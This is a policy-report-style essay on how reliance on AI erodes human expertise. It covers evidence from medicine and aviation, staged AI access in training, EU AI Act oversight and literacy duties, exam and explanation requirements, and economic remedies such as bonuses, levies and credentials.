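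### The case for letting skills go

On some tasks, AI now does much better than unaided experts, so making people practise without it gives someone worse service. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

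Suppose a hospital got the same results on its emergency patients and had doctors diagnose a fifth of them without AI. It would get about 66 more diagnoses wrong for every 1,000 patients while the AI was working. If this practice made the doctors 10 percentage points more accurate during outages (an invented figure), the AI would have to be down about 40% of the time for the errors prevented to equal the errors added.

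This is a good argument against practising on patients but a weaker one against practising at all, because doctors can work through old cases whose answers are known. That takes time but doesn't put anyone at risk.

The evidence is mixed for the common argument that experts need to keep their skills so they can check the AI's work. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI alone did better than the person alone. It also cites a trial in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A person who is less accurate than the AI but can overrule it may introduce more errors than she removes.

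Checking is more likely to help when the person knows something the AI doesn't. In a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with what they knew. Information about the context of the case did improve it. A hospital might therefore gain more from doctors who are good at examining patients and taking histories than from doctors who try to beat the AI at reading images.

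Unfamiliar cases are another reason to keep people in practice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2023 that AI made consultants more productive on tasks within its abilities but worse on a task outside them, because they stuck too closely to its output. AI can do far more now, but the tasks it still can't do may also be hard for people, and practice on ordinary cases may not prepare anyone for them.

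Outages are a simpler reason to maintain people's ability to work without AI, because even an AI that outperforms every expert is useless when it is down. An outage at a large supplier could affect many hospitals at once, leaving none of them able to take the others' patients.

People value some skills for their own sake. Chess players still train, although computers have long been better at the game. Valuing a skill in this way is a good reason for a person to keep practising it and for a school to teach it, but it doesn't by itself show that an employer should pay for the practice.

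### Hand flying at airlines

Aviation has the longest experience with rules of this kind. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002, which encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when workload is low. The alert is advisory and sets no minimum number of hours of manual flying.

American rules on training go further. Since March 2019, they have required airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and to hand-fly departures and arrivals on instruments. The training addresses a real weakness. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues years earlier, almost all the Boeing 747 pilots had trouble when their airspeed readings failed.

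It is much less clear whether the advice has changed what pilots do. In a 2016 audit, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and lacked a sufficient process for assessing their manual flying skills. Pilots with more recent practice do fly more precisely, which supports the idea behind the alert. But an airline whose manual encourages hand flying can still discourage it in practice, for example if pilots fear being flagged by its flight-monitoring system.

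Other employers could copy the simulator more easily than the advice. A bank or hospital could keep a file of its AI's past failures and have staff work through them without the AI's help, to practice the rare cases that matter most.

### Staged access in medical training

Medical educators have proposed stricter rules for trainees than airlines have for experienced pilots. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, Keren, Desai and West (2026) suggest settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a doctor gets access to AI, access in stages, and having doctors commit to a judgment before consulting the AI.

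A minimum number of cases is easy to enforce, but some trainees will reach it without becoming competent. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training* recommends basing access to AI on performance instead of year of training. Trainees would begin by using AI in teaching exercises that contain no identifiable patients and by critiquing its output. They would use it for supervised notes or decisions only after a supervisor had seen them do that work competently.

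*AI In Dental Education* adapts a three-phase plan by Ke and colleagues (2026) to dentistry. In the first phase, students may use AI to study, but not to do the reasoning they are supposed to learn. They work without AI when they take written and oral exams, interpret X-rays and plan treatments.

Huang and Vishnoi's model gives some support to waiting until trainees are competent before letting them use AI, since a more skilled learner can safely hand over more of her work. But if the AI is better than any human could become, waiting only delays the loss of skill.

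Trainees therefore need to keep practicing after they get access to AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes restricting AI until trainees have basic clinical competence and then monitoring their skills over the long term. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study, cancer-care staff suggested that clinicians do a set amount of work without AI. For example, they said radiologists should still be able to outline structures on a scan by hand. They also suggested that younger doctors redo work the AI has done.

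Trainees probably learn less from redoing the AI's work if they have already seen its answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes an "AI-Off" test for case conferences, exams and surgical planning. Trainees would first give their own assessment, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Examiners would mark their reasoning, not whether they agreed with the AI.

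These proposals are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether staged access makes doctors better at working alone. The trials on attempting a task first come closest, and their results are mixed. A fair test would assign some training programmes to staged access and others to open access, then compare their trainees' unaided work several years later. It should also count any harm to patients from withholding a useful tool.

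Tsim and colleagues object that rules for a whole year group don't address the decisions trainees make from one task to the next. They cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. If a hospital restricts its own system, many of its trainees could use another one.

Tsim and colleagues propose that trainees sort each task by how much AI should do. AI could do a task alone, extend the work of someone already expert, or support a learner who still does the thinking. Learners and human experts would do other tasks without AI. Trainees need to know their own limits to sort tasks correctly, but in a study of 157 first-year medical students that Tsim and colleagues cite, 95–98% overestimated their performance. A supervisor should probably do the sorting at first.

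Some employers have begun to use similar rules. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, the oil company Shell requires staff early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI. This keeps them in practice at defining problems, but not necessarily at solving them.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes duties that appear to protect human skill in the use of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose whom to hire. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Suppliers must also help the people overseeing the systems stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

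The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Necessary competence" could include being able to do the task without AI, but the article doesn't explicitly require this. A recruiter who can no longer assess candidates herself might know how to overrule a hiring system but not notice when its recommendation is wrong.

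The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for the police and border control. A second person helps less if both have lost the skill in the same way, because they may miss the same errors.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard had come out, the one on quality management.

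The European Union requires organisations that supply or use AI to promote AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, but lawmakers have weakened this duty. From February 2025, these organisations had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

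The same regulation lets the European Commission limit the oversight duty for some AI in regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products this covers.

Even a strict AI literacy duty would do little to stop skill erosion. A doctor can understand how an AI system works and when it tends to fail, yet be out of practice at reading scans. In Caosun and Aral's model, even a fully informed worker lets her skill decline, because the early gains are worth more to her than the later losses.

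The duty to make people aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility on suppliers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the screen won't give people more time to think if their manager allows only two minutes for each case.

Nobody can evaluate the oversight duties until they apply, and regulators will then have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with real people, which take far more resources. A regulator could ask organisations to insert known errors into the AI's output and record how many the overseers catch. To detect skill erosion, the regulator would also need overseers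 to do some cases without the AI.

### Exams and explanations

Schools can test what students can do without AI by holding supervised exams. In the Turkish school trial, closed-book exams revealed a loss that did not show in the students' practice scores. Exams also give students a reason to practise without AI, since work that the AI did for them won't help them in the exam.

An upcoming exam isn't always enough to stop students from asking AI for answers. In the trial, students with the ordinary chatbot still did so, although an exam followed every practice session. Frequent tests with prompt results might correct this, but the trial didn't examine that. It provides better evidence that supervised exams measure skill than that they protect it. Exams also take staff time, and they suit a set of equations better than a month-long research project.

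Asking people to explain their work is another way to test whether they understand it. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public with their authors' names.

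The video is a weaker test than an exam, because an author who can explain a proof might be unable to find or check one alone. The author could also read out an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Nobody has yet evaluated the rule. One way to evaluate it would be to question a random sample of authors live and see whether good videos predict good answers.

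### Matching economic remedies to causes

*Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they could already see deskilling. Their impressions don't establish that it is happening, but they suggest that many employers are already aware of the risk, so changing incentives may achieve more than another warning.

If managers let skills decline because they expect to leave soon, a firm can tie part of their pay to how well their staff work unaided. In Caosun and Aral's model with α = 1 and β = 1, a manager with a ten-year horizon would have a worker hand over an eighth of her work to AI, while one with a three-year horizon would choose about a quarter. To bring the short-term manager back to an eighth, the bonus would have to count a point of unaided skill 0.58 times as much as a point of output (calculated for this report).

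The scheme lowers the firm's output in the first few years. It fails if managers can prepare staff for the test without keeping them in practice, so someone else should choose the tasks and the date. Paying part of the bonus several years after the manager leaves would also encourage her to plan further ahead, but her successor's mistakes could then reduce it.

Portable credentials, such as a certificate for unaided work, would let workers prove their skill to other employers. Firms might then compete by offering jobs that build skill, as they sometimes do in *Managing the Human Fallback*, where employers can already see how skilled each worker is.

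But a credential could also reduce training. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in 1999 that firms may pay for training in general skills when wages rise less steeply than skill, because the firms keep part of the benefit. If a certificate forces an employer to pay trained staff their full value, the employer loses that reason to train them, and workers may have to pay for the training themselves through fees or lower starting wages. A credential also does little for someone who can't change jobs. It may even worsen the augmentation trap for her, because the skill she is losing would be worth more elsewhere.

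When the loss of skill harms others, as with shared knowledge, a government could charge for AI use or pay people to keep their skills. If, in the same model, each point of a worker's skill is worth 0.2 a year to people outside the firm, the firm would take that value into account if it were charged 0.15 for each unit of work it gave to AI, or received 0.2 for each point of its worker's skill. Either policy would cut the worker's reliance on AI from 12.5% to 5% (new calculations).

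Firms and their customers would pay the charge, while taxpayers would fund the subsidy. The charge would also discourage helpful uses, such as the AI-written cover letters that taught people more than practice did, and push some staff towards untaxed personal accounts. The subsidy would need reliable tests of unaided skill, and much of the money would go to people who would have kept their skills anyway. Nobody has measured the benefit to outsiders, so a government could easily set either amount far too high or too low.

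Where firms have automated the tasks that juniors learn from, the remedy is to protect junior posts. A firm that does this alone pays for training that its competitors can use. In the example from *Managing the Human Fallback*, this lets a competitor earn 0.26 more per worker than the firm that trains. If the two firms had the same number of workers, transferring 0.13 per worker from the competitor to the firm that trains would equalize their profits. An industry could do this through a levy that every firm pays and only firms with trainees can claim.

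A levy that funds junior posts can fail if the juniors don't get to practise the work. A law firm could collect the money for ten juniors who spend all day approving AI-written contracts. The scheme would therefore have to specify which tasks juniors do themselves, and somebody would have to update that list as the skills worth learning change.
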